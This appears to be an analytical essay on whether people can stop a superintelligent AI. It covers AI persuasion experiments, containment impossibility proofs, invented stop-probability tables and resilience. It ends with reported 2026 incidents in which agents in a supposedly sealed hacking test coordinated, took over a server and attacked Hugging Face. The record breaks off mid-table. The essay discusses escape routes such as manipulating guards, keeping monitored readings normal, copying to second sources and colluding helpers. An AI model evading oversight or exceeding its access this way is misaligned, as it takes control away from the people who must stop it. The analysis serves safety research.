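A team of testers can look for weaknesses by attacking the defences. Carlsmith suggests that if an escape would take five steps, the team can attempt each step separately, so that succeeding at one doesn't let the system escape. The results are reassuring only if the testers are about as capable as the system, and testers that capable would probably have to be AI systems. Restricting the system's own capabilities also has a limit, because a system restricted enough would no longer be a superintelligence.

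Carlsmith concludes that people should be very sceptical of any safety plan that relies on them to block a superintelligence's options without help from trusted AIs that outperform humans. He is much more hopeful about earlier, weaker systems, whose plans people might at least recognise, and he wants option control to give people time to develop a reliable science of motivation control. His view supports the hose argument when the AI is modestly more capable than the people trying to stop it, which is also when they need the argument least.

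### Persuading the person at the switch

AI systems can already out-persuade skilled people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table compares the shift in their ratings with the shift after a chat unrelated to politics.

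| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments beat the AI average by more than chance would explain. In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

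The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner had made things up.

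A guard who expects manipulation differs from these volunteers, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, hadn't been told to resist persuasion, and lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy. Shifting someone's opinion by about 13 points on a 100-point scale is also far less than getting a trained guard to break a rule. But knowing that he is talking to a machine may not protect the guard much, since earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

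The AI's effect on people's attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading does little to protect an off switch, because the system may only need the guard to hesitate for an hour.

The closest test of a guard who has been warned dates from the 2000s and is much weaker evidence. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI system locked in a computer and tried to persuade volunteers over text chat to let him out. The volunteers knew what he was trying to do and could win money by refusing. He has said that he won three of five games. The sample is tiny, and he never published the conversations, so outsiders can't tell what persuaded the volunteers who let him out. Still, his results make it hard to assume that a warning is enough.

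The experiments suggest that restricting how much the system can say to the guard is a practical defence. Slowing its output would remove the advantage it gets from saying more, but the system would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. It would be safer still if the guard never talked to the system and acted only on instrument readings. Someone would then have to write a rule for which readings call for a shutdown, and a smart system could try to keep the readings normal.

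### How the chances multiply

A successful stop needs four things to go right. People have to notice the danger in time, decide to act, and make the cut, and the system must have no second source. Suppose each has a 90% chance, given that the earlier ones have gone right. The chance of all four is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%

So a defence that looks strong at every step fails about one time in three. The next table shows how this failure rate might change as the capability gap grows. The percentages are invented, and only their order is based on an argument.

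| | Small gap | Wide gap | Very wide gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing in time | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Deciding to act | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Making the cut | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| No second source | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Successful stop | 66% | 29% | 4% |

As the agent gets smarter, people's chance of making the cut falls least, because that step is mostly physical. A circuit breaker opens just as easily whatever is running behind it, unless the agent has already interfered with it. The chance of noticing in time falls most, because it depends on understanding what the agent is doing, and a plan that people can't recognise could bring it close to zero. Noticing late also makes a second source more likely, since the agent has had longer to find one.

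Working on the weakest factor makes sense. When the gap is very wide, making the cut perfectly reliable would raise the chance of success only from 4% to 5%, but restoring the chance of noticing to 90% would raise it to 17%. People could also arrange for the system to shut down every evening and stay off until somebody chooses to restart it. Stopping it would no longer depend on noticing the danger in time, although people who restart a useful system every morning would soon do it out of habit.

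Additional choke points help if closing any one of them stops the system, but not if the system can switch between them. A data centre that needs both electricity and cooling gives people two chances to stop it, while a system that can run in either of two data centres has to be stopped at both. The results below assume that every factor is 90%.

| Arrangement | Chance of a successful stop |
|---|---|
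| Two data centres, both of which people must close | 59% |
| One choke point | 66% |
| Two choke points, with the same people watching and deciding | 72% |
| Two choke points, each with its own watchers and decision-makers | 83% |
| Three choke points, each with its own watchers and decision-makers | 88% |

A second choke point raises the chance of stopping the agent by only six percentage points if the same people control both, because they may still fail to notice the problem or decide to act. Separate teams raise it much more, as long as each can act without the others' permission, but they also cause more false alarms. If each team wrongly shuts the system down in 5% of years, at least one of three teams will do so in about 14% of years, and the town may take the switches away if it keeps losing its water.

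The figures for separate teams also assume that the teams fail independently. If they all read the same logs, whatever fools one team will fool the others. At the very wide gap, even an unlimited number of teams reading the same logs, with perfect decisions and perfect cuts, would stop the system only 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.4).

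## Arguments that a weaker agent can never control a stronger one

In the invented figures for a very wide gap, people still had a 4% chance of stopping the system. Some writers argue that the chance is zero, or will fall to zero in time, however good the choke point is. This is a stronger claim than Carlsmith's hypothesis that only a second superintelligence can restrain the first. If these writers were right, nobody would need to inspect any particular switch or cable, because no design could be good enough.

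### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish and others run for ever. A program that counts to ten finishes, while one that keeps adding 1 until it reaches the largest number never does. It is often hard to tell which a program will do. Suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. Nobody knows whether it would ever stop, because nobody knows whether such a number exists.

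The halting problem is to write a checker that can always tell whether a given program will finish on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can write one. If the checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) compare this program to an author who looks up in a library catalogue whether he will write a sequel, and then does the reverse.

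### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply Turing's result to AI. They imagine a checker for harm, which takes any program and its input and works out whether running it will harm people. Such a checker would also solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program and input for which we want to know whether the program finishes.
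2. Write a new program that first runs the old one, sealed off from the outside world, and then does something that harms people.
3. The new program does harm only if the old one finishes, since otherwise it never gets to the harmful part.
4. Give the new program to the harm checker. The answer "harmful" means that the old program finishes, and "harmless" means that it runs for ever.
5. The harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every program. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so the harm checker can't exist.

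In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues argued in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* that nobody can contain a superintelligence. They call a machine containable if some strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". They assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input, so containing it would require a procedure that can judge every program correctly. Their proof that no single procedure can do this is sound. The published abstract calls "total containment" impossible, where the preprint's had referred to "such containment".

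### What the theorem leaves open

People can often judge a particular program even though no method works for all of them. Alfonseca and colleagues use the example of busy beavers, which are very small programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. The best one known with five internal states took 47,176,870 steps, but in 2016 there were still about 40 others that nobody had proved to run for ever. In 2024 an online group of mathematicians and hobbyists settled every remaining case, and none beat the record. The work took decades for programs far simpler than any AI system, so it shows only what is possible in principle.

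A cautious checker can also work. The program in the proof is like a parcel containing a puzzle-solving machine wired to a bomb that goes off if the machine finishes its puzzle. Any customs officer would refuse the parcel, even though there may be no way to tell whether the machine will finish. The theorem rules out a checker that passes every harmless program and rejects every harmful one, but it allows one that rejects whatever it can't prove harmless within an hour. If its proofs are correct, this checker never passes a harmful program, though it also rejects many harmless ones.

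Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the paper, objects in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that a containment algorithm might never finish. People then couldn't tell whether it was still analysing the threat, which would make the algorithm "unusable". A deadline solves this problem, but it may make the superintelligence much less useful. If people want a superintelligence for tasks too complicated for them to check, a cautious checker will reject most of those tasks.

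The proof doesn't depend on how intelligent either side is. It needs only a machine that can run any program, and a cheap laptop with enough memory can do that. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect such a machine. A superintelligence therefore couldn't write a perfect harm checker for laptops either. Since the theorem holds whichever side is smarter, we can't use it to work out how large a capability gap would make resistance impossible.

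Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They say it isn't obvious that superintelligence would be safe in the same practical sense. That worry is reasonable, but it is based on what a superintelligence might be able to do, and the theorem doesn't strengthen it.

People can cut the power without predicting what the system would do next, as they would with a nightly shutdown. Prediction matters only if they wait for a sign of danger before cutting the power, because no alarm can catch every harmful plan without ever going off by mistake. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, draws a similarly limited lesson, concluding that the argument "does not preclude practical work" on making future systems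 safe.

### Formal results of 2025 and 2026

Melo and colleagues accept that no single procedure can judge every AI system, and conclude that engineers should build systems that can be judged. A neural network with an input of fixed size always finishes, so in principle somebody could test every input. A 40-bit input has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which would take about 13 days to test at a million per second. A 300-bit input has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

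Melo and colleagues therefore propose a filter, a second program that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe default, such as doing nothing. This works for any system that always finishes, but somebody still has to write the filter, which they call the main difficulty. An agent that runs the network in a loop might never finish, which would bring back the halting problem, so they suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps.

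Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that checking one fixed machine gives no guarantee about what it will turn itself into. If a system can rewrite its own code without restriction, no algorithm can always tell from a safe version whether the next version will be safe. Supervision by another AI doesn't solve this, because a weaker supervisor has blind spots, and one strong enough to avoid them is just as hard to certify as the system it supervises.

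He also proves that if a checker tests a finite set of inputs chosen by a fixed rule, a system could fool it by behaving well on those inputs and badly on others. Inspectors can make this harder by choosing their tests at random after the system is finished. If the system misbehaves on 1% of inputs, 500 random tests have a 99% chance of catching it. But a system that misbehaves on one input in a billion would almost certainly pass all 500.

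Gumbau Mezquita concedes much of what the hose argument needs. He accepts that people can in principle check a fixed, finite system, and that a system nobody can verify may still be safe. He also accepts that containment works if people give something up, for example by halting the system after every change until they have checked it again, or by cutting it off from networks and machinery. He counts a system as general only while it keeps rewriting itself without restriction. A superintelligence with frozen code would therefore be "narrow" in his sense, so the conflict he finds between safety and generality comes partly from his definition of "general".

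*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reviews several other recent results with similar limits. Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Agarwal showed that checking a network's alignment on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Großmann is sceptical of alignment, but he points out that general results like Agarwal's describe the worst case, and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify.

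*The Alignment Trap* (2025) states a theorem that for any list of alignment techniques, even an endless one, some system exists that none of them would align. This doesn't show that we can't align a particular system, just as the existence of a lock that none of your keys opens doesn't mean that you can't open your own front door. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue that sufficiently powerful AI systems will be unpredictable. But something unpredictable can still be easy to stop, like a pendulum with a second pendulum hanging from it.

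### Yampolskiy's case

In *On Controllability of AI*, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, asks more broadly how humanity could remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
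|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it thinks he needs the exercise |

Yampolskiy argues that none of the four kinds of control gives people both complete safety and complete control. A car under explicit control may cause a crash, while under delegated control the car makes the decisions. The other two kinds are compromises between safety and control. He also argues that an AI system is dangerous if malicious users can control it, but that anything that prevents them from doing so also takes some control away from everyone else.

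He also uses a paradox to argue that explicit control can't be perfect. A machine ordered to "Disobey!" disobeys whether it complies or not. This is a weak argument about power, because a sergeant who shouts "Disobey!" at his soldiers still commands them, and the paradox applies equally to a very stupid machine.

Yampolskiy's argument from cybernetics is more relevant to the capability gap. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy argues that people can't model a superintelligence and therefore can't regulate it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to keep its behaviour within chosen limits. But shutting a system off doesn't always require a model of it. A circuit breaker, for example, can cut power to a house without a model of what the appliances are doing.

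Yampolskiy's argument depends heavily on the standard he sets. He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and asks for 100% certainty. He accepts that some control may be possible in some situations, but thinks partial safety isn't enough when humanity's survival is at stake. He also says there is wide agreement that limiting what a superintelligence can do is at best a temporary measure.

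The word "permanently" makes his thesis easier to defend but less informative, since any constant risk of escape makes an escape certain eventually. People have a 95% chance of holding the system for 50 years if the risk is 0.1% a year, but an 8% chance if it is 5% a year. The thesis is true in both cases, though the difference would matter a great deal to most people. They don't need permanent control if they use those years to dismantle the system, but the risk continues if they keep it running because they have come to rely on it.

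Yampolskiy quotes an objection from Yudkowsky, who says that calling a task impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky admits that when he has called something impossible himself, he meant only that he couldn't see a way to do it.

### Uncontrollable by definition

Yampolskiy also collects other writers' statements, including one that superhuman intelligences are "by definition capable of escaping any artificial constraints". Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, develops this idea into an argument, which comes down to three lines:

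- A superintelligence is more intelligent than every human.
- Anyone who limits what a superintelligence can do is at least as intelligent as it is.
- Therefore no human can limit what a superintelligence can do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is true by definition. The second is a claim about the world, and Rudnick knows that it fails for ordinary minds. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* has no brain, but it invades an ant's muscles, makes the ant climb a plant and bite into a leaf, and then grows out of the ant's body. He therefore applies the premise only to superintelligences. He suggests that limits might stop working beyond some threshold of intelligence, though he doesn't claim to know why. But the existence of such a threshold is the point in dispute, so he can't assume it.

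Rudnick compares controlling a superintelligence to playing chess against AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play far better than any human. Nobody can beat it in a fair game without being at least as good. He thinks the contest with a superintelligence is similar, except that the only rules are the laws of physics. This comparison helps the hose argument, because the laws of physics allow a person to pull out a plug.

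Rudnick considers two objections. People might give a system a goal while it is still weak, and it might keep that goal as it grows. Or a superintelligence might agree to a limit. Rudnick replies that neither counts as "significant" control, which has to result from what people do and last as long as the system does. The system could withdraw its consent, and even a cosmic ray could change its goal by flipping a bit in its memory. But Rudnick thinks a more intelligent machine could control a superintelligence, and a cosmic ray could also disable a limit set by that machine. His standard is so strict that it may rule out his own example of successful control.

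Suppose a cleaner accidentally unplugs a superintelligence in its first week, and its owners scrap it the next day. According to Rudnick's middle line, either the cleaner was at least as intelligent as the machine, or the machine was never a superintelligence. A definition can guarantee that nobody ever stops a superintelligence, but only by excluding every machine that somebody stops. We would then have to ask whether anyone could build a machine that meets the definition, and we can't answer that by definition. If the word keeps its usual meaning, it remains an open question whether a cleaner could unplug a superintelligence.

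### Steering and stopping

Most of these arguments are about steering an agent rather than stopping it. Steering means getting the agent to do some things and avoid others while it keeps running. To steer an AI system, people have to tell good actions from bad ones for as long as it runs, which gets harder as its plans become harder to understand. Switching the system off takes the same action whatever it was planning.

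Alfonseca's harm checker has to let harmless programs run, and Yampolskiy's passenger still wants to get somewhere. Someone who cuts the power gives up those benefits but doesn't need to understand the system. The system may still hide, copy itself or talk the person out of it. These theorems don't settle whether it would succeed, because that depends on the particular system and its surroundings.

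Stopping a stronger agent is also easier at some times than at others. A person who can't fly can keep an airliner on the ground by parking a lorry in front of it. After takeoff, she could still shut down the engines, but she would then need someone who can steer.

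## What the weaker side can add: AI tools, numbers and the will to act

The hose analogy pits one weak person against one strong one, so it leaves out the help that people facing a dangerous AI system would have from machines and from each other. Someone who has to land an airliner without knowing how can similarly switch on the autopilot and call the control tower.

### People with AI against AI

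The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that a dangerous AI system should be compared with people who have AI, which makes chess a poor analogy. A chess player faces the program alone, but people defending themselves against an AI system would use every tool they had, including other AI systems. Barak and Edelman picture two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and another in which AI does every job.

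If both firms have equally good engineers, the all-AI firm can only win through better leadership. Barak and Edelman therefore distinguish short-term from long-term goals. A short-term goal has a result that someone can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design that must carry a given load or a program that must pass certain tests. Raising a company's value over a decade and taking over the world are long-term goals. They need plans that span years and involve many other agents, and nobody can be confident that such a plan is good until someone has carried it out.

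Barak and Edelman accept that powerful AI systems with long-term goals may exist. But they argue that people would lose control only if every powerful AI system in several key fields were of this kind. Otherwise people could use systems with short-term goals to do the engineering, secure their computers and watch the other AI systems, while making the long-term decisions themselves.

Barak and Edelman expect extra intelligence to help less with long-term decisions, because the world is harder to predict further ahead. Their evidence includes Swedish men's scores on army entrance exams. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.85 for chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees and 0.7 for members of parliament, yet the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, Barak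 and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%. However, like Grace's figures on IQ and earnings, the scores only compare people with one another.

Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it. People took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can learn it. An AI adviser could likewise propose a plan, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and explain it in terms a manager can check. But an AI chief executive might have a plan with no short explanation, just as a chess program might sacrifice its queen based on millions of possible continuations. Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible boards would blindly trust such an AI.

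One reader objected that an AI system needs only one brilliant long-term plan, so it isn't enough to show that most such plans fail. Another pointed out that scientists often pursue programmes for many years, while many executives think mainly about the next quarter.

Adding a person to an AI system makes it stronger only if the person still contributes something, and in chess that may no longer be the case. In the 1990s and 2000s, people working with chess programs regularly beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human would now add nothing.

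### Which of the 2022 premises still hold

Much of the argument depended on what AI could do in 2022, and some of that has changed.

| Premise in 2022 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, has had little success outside games and simple settings | Overtaken: companies use it to train models to write software, solve mathematics problems and operate computers |
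| Training gets much harder as tasks get longer | Still true, but the obstacle has moved to longer tasks |
| Powerful systems will learn from short-term objectives | Partly overtaken: models first learn to predict the next word, but later training also rewards the results of many steps |
| More intelligence gives little advantage in manipulating people | Overtaken for short text conversations, in which AI has out-persuaded champion debaters |
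| Long-term strategy offers AI little advantage over people | Still untested over years |

Barak and Edelman had good reason to expect trouble with long tasks. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, and the system gets a reward only if it reaches the end. It will finish about 36% of 20-step tasks (0.95^20) but only 0.6% of 100-step tasks, so it has almost no successes to learn from. With a 0.5% chance per step, it finishes about 61% of the 100-step tasks. More reliable models can therefore learn from much longer tasks. Software also shares an advantage that Barak and Edelman saw in games, because developers can reset it and let the system try again, which they can't do with a company or a war.

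They also argued that training on short tasks wouldn't produce long-term schemes. An AI that writes code and is rewarded separately for each task has no reason to fail today's task to make tomorrow's easier. This reasoning is weaker when a single task lasts for days, since training can then reward an early sacrifice that helps later in the task.

After the incidents of summer 2026, One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* observes that an AI agent can take a goal, make a plan, change it when something goes wrong, and involve real people without being asked. This behavior makes the AI tools on the human side less dependable than Barak and Edelman expected, because their argument relied on short-term systems having no long-term goals of their own. It doesn't show that AI can plan better than people over a decade.

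### Limiting power instead of intelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion without dividing AI systems by their goals. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they say that the danger lies in power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Greater capability may give an AI system more power, and more power may lead to loss of control. People who expect a superintelligence usually have little hope of keeping capable systems from gaining power, so they try to make sure that a powerful system would have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining so much power.

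A town could apply Narayanan and Kapoor's methods to the AI system that runs its waterworks. The system could open valves but have no access to the payroll or the passwords, which security engineers call least privilege. A circuit breaker could stop the pumps if the pressure passed a fixed limit, and a simpler, more reliable AI system could monitor the more capable one. Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend that a person approve every action, because they think that in most settings the person would end up approving actions without really checking them, or a competitor who skipped the approvals would win the business.

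*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a later restatement, adds that many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A better algorithm doesn't by itself give a system a bank account or access to a building. Kapoor likewise says in a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems need people and institutions to make choices before they can wield power in the real world.

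An economic model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) also treats power as something an AI system must spend resources to acquire. The system may start with none, and has to take it from weaker people before it can take it from stronger ones. That would warn the stronger people, provided they noticed what was happening to the weaker ones. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) agrees that companies and states race to build AI because they equate intelligence with power, but is much more pessimistic. It claims that no human institution could reliably control a superintelligence.

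Narayanan and Kapoor also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They make an exception for tasks like chess, where speed matters so much that a person can hardly do better than defer to the program. But they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiments with debaters and canvassers don't refute the prediction about persuasion, since people lose nothing by changing an opinion and many are happy to give to charity.

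AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that there is no reason for the ceiling to sit exactly at the human level. In 1980, an observer might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Researchers later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and then did better still by combining forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this is their point, because better tools also raise human ability. Their answer holds only while the people using the tools add something to them, and in chess people stopped doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

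### More than one choke point

The hose analogy suggests finding one good place to cut. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan warn against relying on a single choke point to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. They reject the comparison to nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium. The methods for building AI are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. If restricting access were the main defence, one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it.

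They prefer resilience, which means spreading many defences across society to help it withstand and recover from harm. Their main example is software security. Programs that automatically search for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years and are free to anyone. Attackers have them too, but defenders have gained more, partly because they have fuller access to their own systems. In a newer case described by Schneier on Security, Mozilla used Anthropic's model Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, then fixed them. Fixing a flaw removes it for every attacker, however intelligent, though a better attacker might find another.

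Most organisations are less well prepared than Mozilla. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among those at real risk. They add that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites before the defences improved. Society recovered from those attacks, but a longer period of weakness could matter much more if an AI system used it to gain control of computers that people couldn't reach.

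### When the helpers fail

An AI helper may have the same fault as the system it guards against. Two copies of the same model would tend to miss the same dangerous plans. Even models from different companies may share some blind spots, because they learn from much of the same text.

A helper could also side with the other system. The AI Futures Project compares this to espionage, where an intelligence agency needs good passwords but must also worry that its own staff are working for the enemy. The project, like Carlsmith, sees control without alignment (making sure a system wants what people want) mainly as a way to buy time. Once the systems are much more capable, people need to know whether their helpers are on their side.

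Platformer reports that outside researchers spent six days studying a swarm of AI agents that had coordinated an attack during security tests. This is evidence that AI agents can work together without permission, but these agents weren't guards that had changed sides, so the case doesn't show how often a guard would work with other agents against people. A simple program that only checks water pressure won't join such a plot, but it can detect one only if the pressure changes.

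Even a loyal AI helper may be less capable than its opponent. Suppose the strongest AI system gains 400 Elo points a year at some contest, and people trust only systems they have tested for six months. Their helper will be 200 points behind, which gives it an expected score of about 24%. If AI improves twice as fast, the helper will be 400 points behind and its expected score will fall to 9%. These rates are invented, but they show that with helpers, the gap depends on how fast AI improves and how long people take to trust it, rather than on how intelligent people are. But if the system that escapes is last year's model, the defenders may have a better one.

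People also have to be ready to use their tools. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises in which participants had to handle an urgent loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Its report on the exercises, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do.

### Numbers on both sides

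Barak and Edelman give another reason not to compare a single person with a single machine. Very simple parts can carry out any computation if there are enough of them and they interact in the right way. The system's abilities then depend more on its total resources than on the complexity of each part. They think language, printing and the internet have done something similar for people.

Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that the most powerful human actors have been groups equipped with technology, and that other agents can form groups and build technology too. One reader of the newsletter Understanding AI expects a rogue AI system to face many other AI systems directed by humans. Another argues that even a system with human-level ability would resemble a genius if it thought hundreds of times faster, and that millions of copies could divide the work.

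The human side's numbers are an advantage only if people agree on what to do. A billion people could probably close a given data centre, but most will never hear of a reason to, and some will depend on it for their living.

### Losing control without a contest

People might also hand over control voluntarily, a little at a time. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) sets out how this could become an existential risk, or "x-risk":

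1. AI systems become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People therefore give them most decisions where competence matters.
3. The systems can often take further decisions that nobody meant to give them, because they can manipulate situations.
4. Once AI systems make most decisions, people no longer control the future.
5. A future that people don't control will be bad by human standards.

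AI Impacts illustrates the pattern with driving, where keeping a person at the wheel may soon become a disadvantage and therefore rare. The argument doesn't require a superintelligence. It may also apply if AI systems are only cheaper or faster than people, so people could gradually lose control even to systems whose decisions aren't much better than theirs.

AI Impacts quotes several people with similar concerns. In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that people would find it increasingly hard to control events directly once machines did "nearly all productive work, including management, investment, and the design of new machines". In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that AI personal assistants might feed their users biased information and gradually take over their decisions, until the assistants were in effect running large companies.

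Ajeya Cotra, who also works on AI risk, compared people training a system much smarter than themselves to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company. He needs an adult to run it until he grows up, but has no trusted adult to help him choose one. He can't use interviews, work trials or references to work out which of the many applicants care about him and which are just good at seeming to.

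The boy may have the legal right to sack the manager. In the hose analogy, he can reach the fold and is strong enough to close it. But he can't tell when he should sack the manager, and if he does it, he still has a company he doesn't know how to run.

AI Impacts' main counterargument is that people already own software far better than they are at many tasks, and it hasn't disempowered them. A driver whose navigation program chooses every turn still chooses the destination and can see whether she has arrived. Success is harder to judge when the goal is a well-run company and the AI system running the company also writes the reports on its performance. The last of the five steps is also open to doubt, since a good trustee can serve a child who controls nothing. But a child with no power over the trustee would be relying on the trustee's motives.

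Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to keep people in charge because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Yet the forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most or all of their big decisions. Losing customers would give a company reason to replace a bad system, but if the system worked well, the company could be left with nobody else able to run the business.

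### What it costs to stop

Even people who can stop a system, and suspect that they should, have to consider what they would lose. If stopping it is certain to prevent the harm, it is worth doing only when

pH > C

Here p is the chance that the system will cause a disaster if it keeps running, H is the harm the disaster would do, and C is the cost of stopping. Therefore p has to exceed C/H. Suppose a disaster would cost a town $200 million. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

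| How the town uses the system | Cost of stopping it | Chance of disaster needed to justify stopping |
|---|---|---|
| It advises the engineers at the waterworks | $200,000 | 0.1% |
| It runs the pumps, and staff regularly practise running them by hand | $2 million | 1% |
| It runs the pumps, and nobody else can | $20 million | 10% |
| It also runs the hospital and the power grid | $120 million | 60% |

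The town may never find a good time to stop the system, even if the system doesn't resist or deceive anyone. Suppose the engineers put the chance of disaster at 2% while the staff can still run the pumps. That is enough to justify stopping, but they wait until they are surer. A few years later they put the chance at 8%, but by then nobody remembers how to run the pumps, so stopping would be justified only if the chance were at least 10%.

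The table keeps the harm fixed, although a system that also runs the hospital could do more damage. If the harm grew as fast as the cost, the threshold wouldn't change. If the disaster were human extinction, H would be so large that even a small chance would justify an enormous cost. But people disagree about that chance, whereas everyone can see the cost. A laboratory that pauses a model it is still training loses time and money, but if a hospital loses its systems in the middle of the night, patients may die.

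The people who decide may not be the ones in danger, either. Suppose the system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the expected harm is $20 million, and stopping it would cost $5 million. The town as a whole should stop it. But if the company that operates the system would pay the whole cost of stopping and suffer only 5% of the harm, it would spend $5 million to avoid an expected loss of $1 million.

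The town can limit the disruption from a shutdown in advance by keeping the pumps, hospital and power grid on separate systems, so that stopping one doesn't stop the others, and by having staff run the pumps by hand one day a month. These precautions are a form of the resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. The two suspect that governments neglect resilience because it needs many agencies to cooperate, while one order from the top can restrict an AI company. Competition also discourages the precautions, because a private operator that pays for the monthly practice has higher costs than one that doesn't, and its customers get nothing for the extra money in a year without an emergency.

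## What happened when people stopped AI systems

The earlier tables used invented probabilities for noticing a danger, deciding to act and cutting the system off. In 2026 people had to take all three steps with real AI agents that had gone beyond their limits. None of these agents was a superintelligence, but we can date each step.

The most serious case began when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from these tests broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an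 organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

The table lists four occasions in 2026 on which agents lost their access or stopped running. All times are in UTC.

| What the agents did | Start | Discovery | Halt | Who held the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took over a shared server at OpenAI | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July | OpenAI |
| Attacked Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July at Hugging Face, 20 July at OpenAI | 12 July for many agents, 13 July for the rest | Hugging Face for its own systems, OpenAI for the agents |
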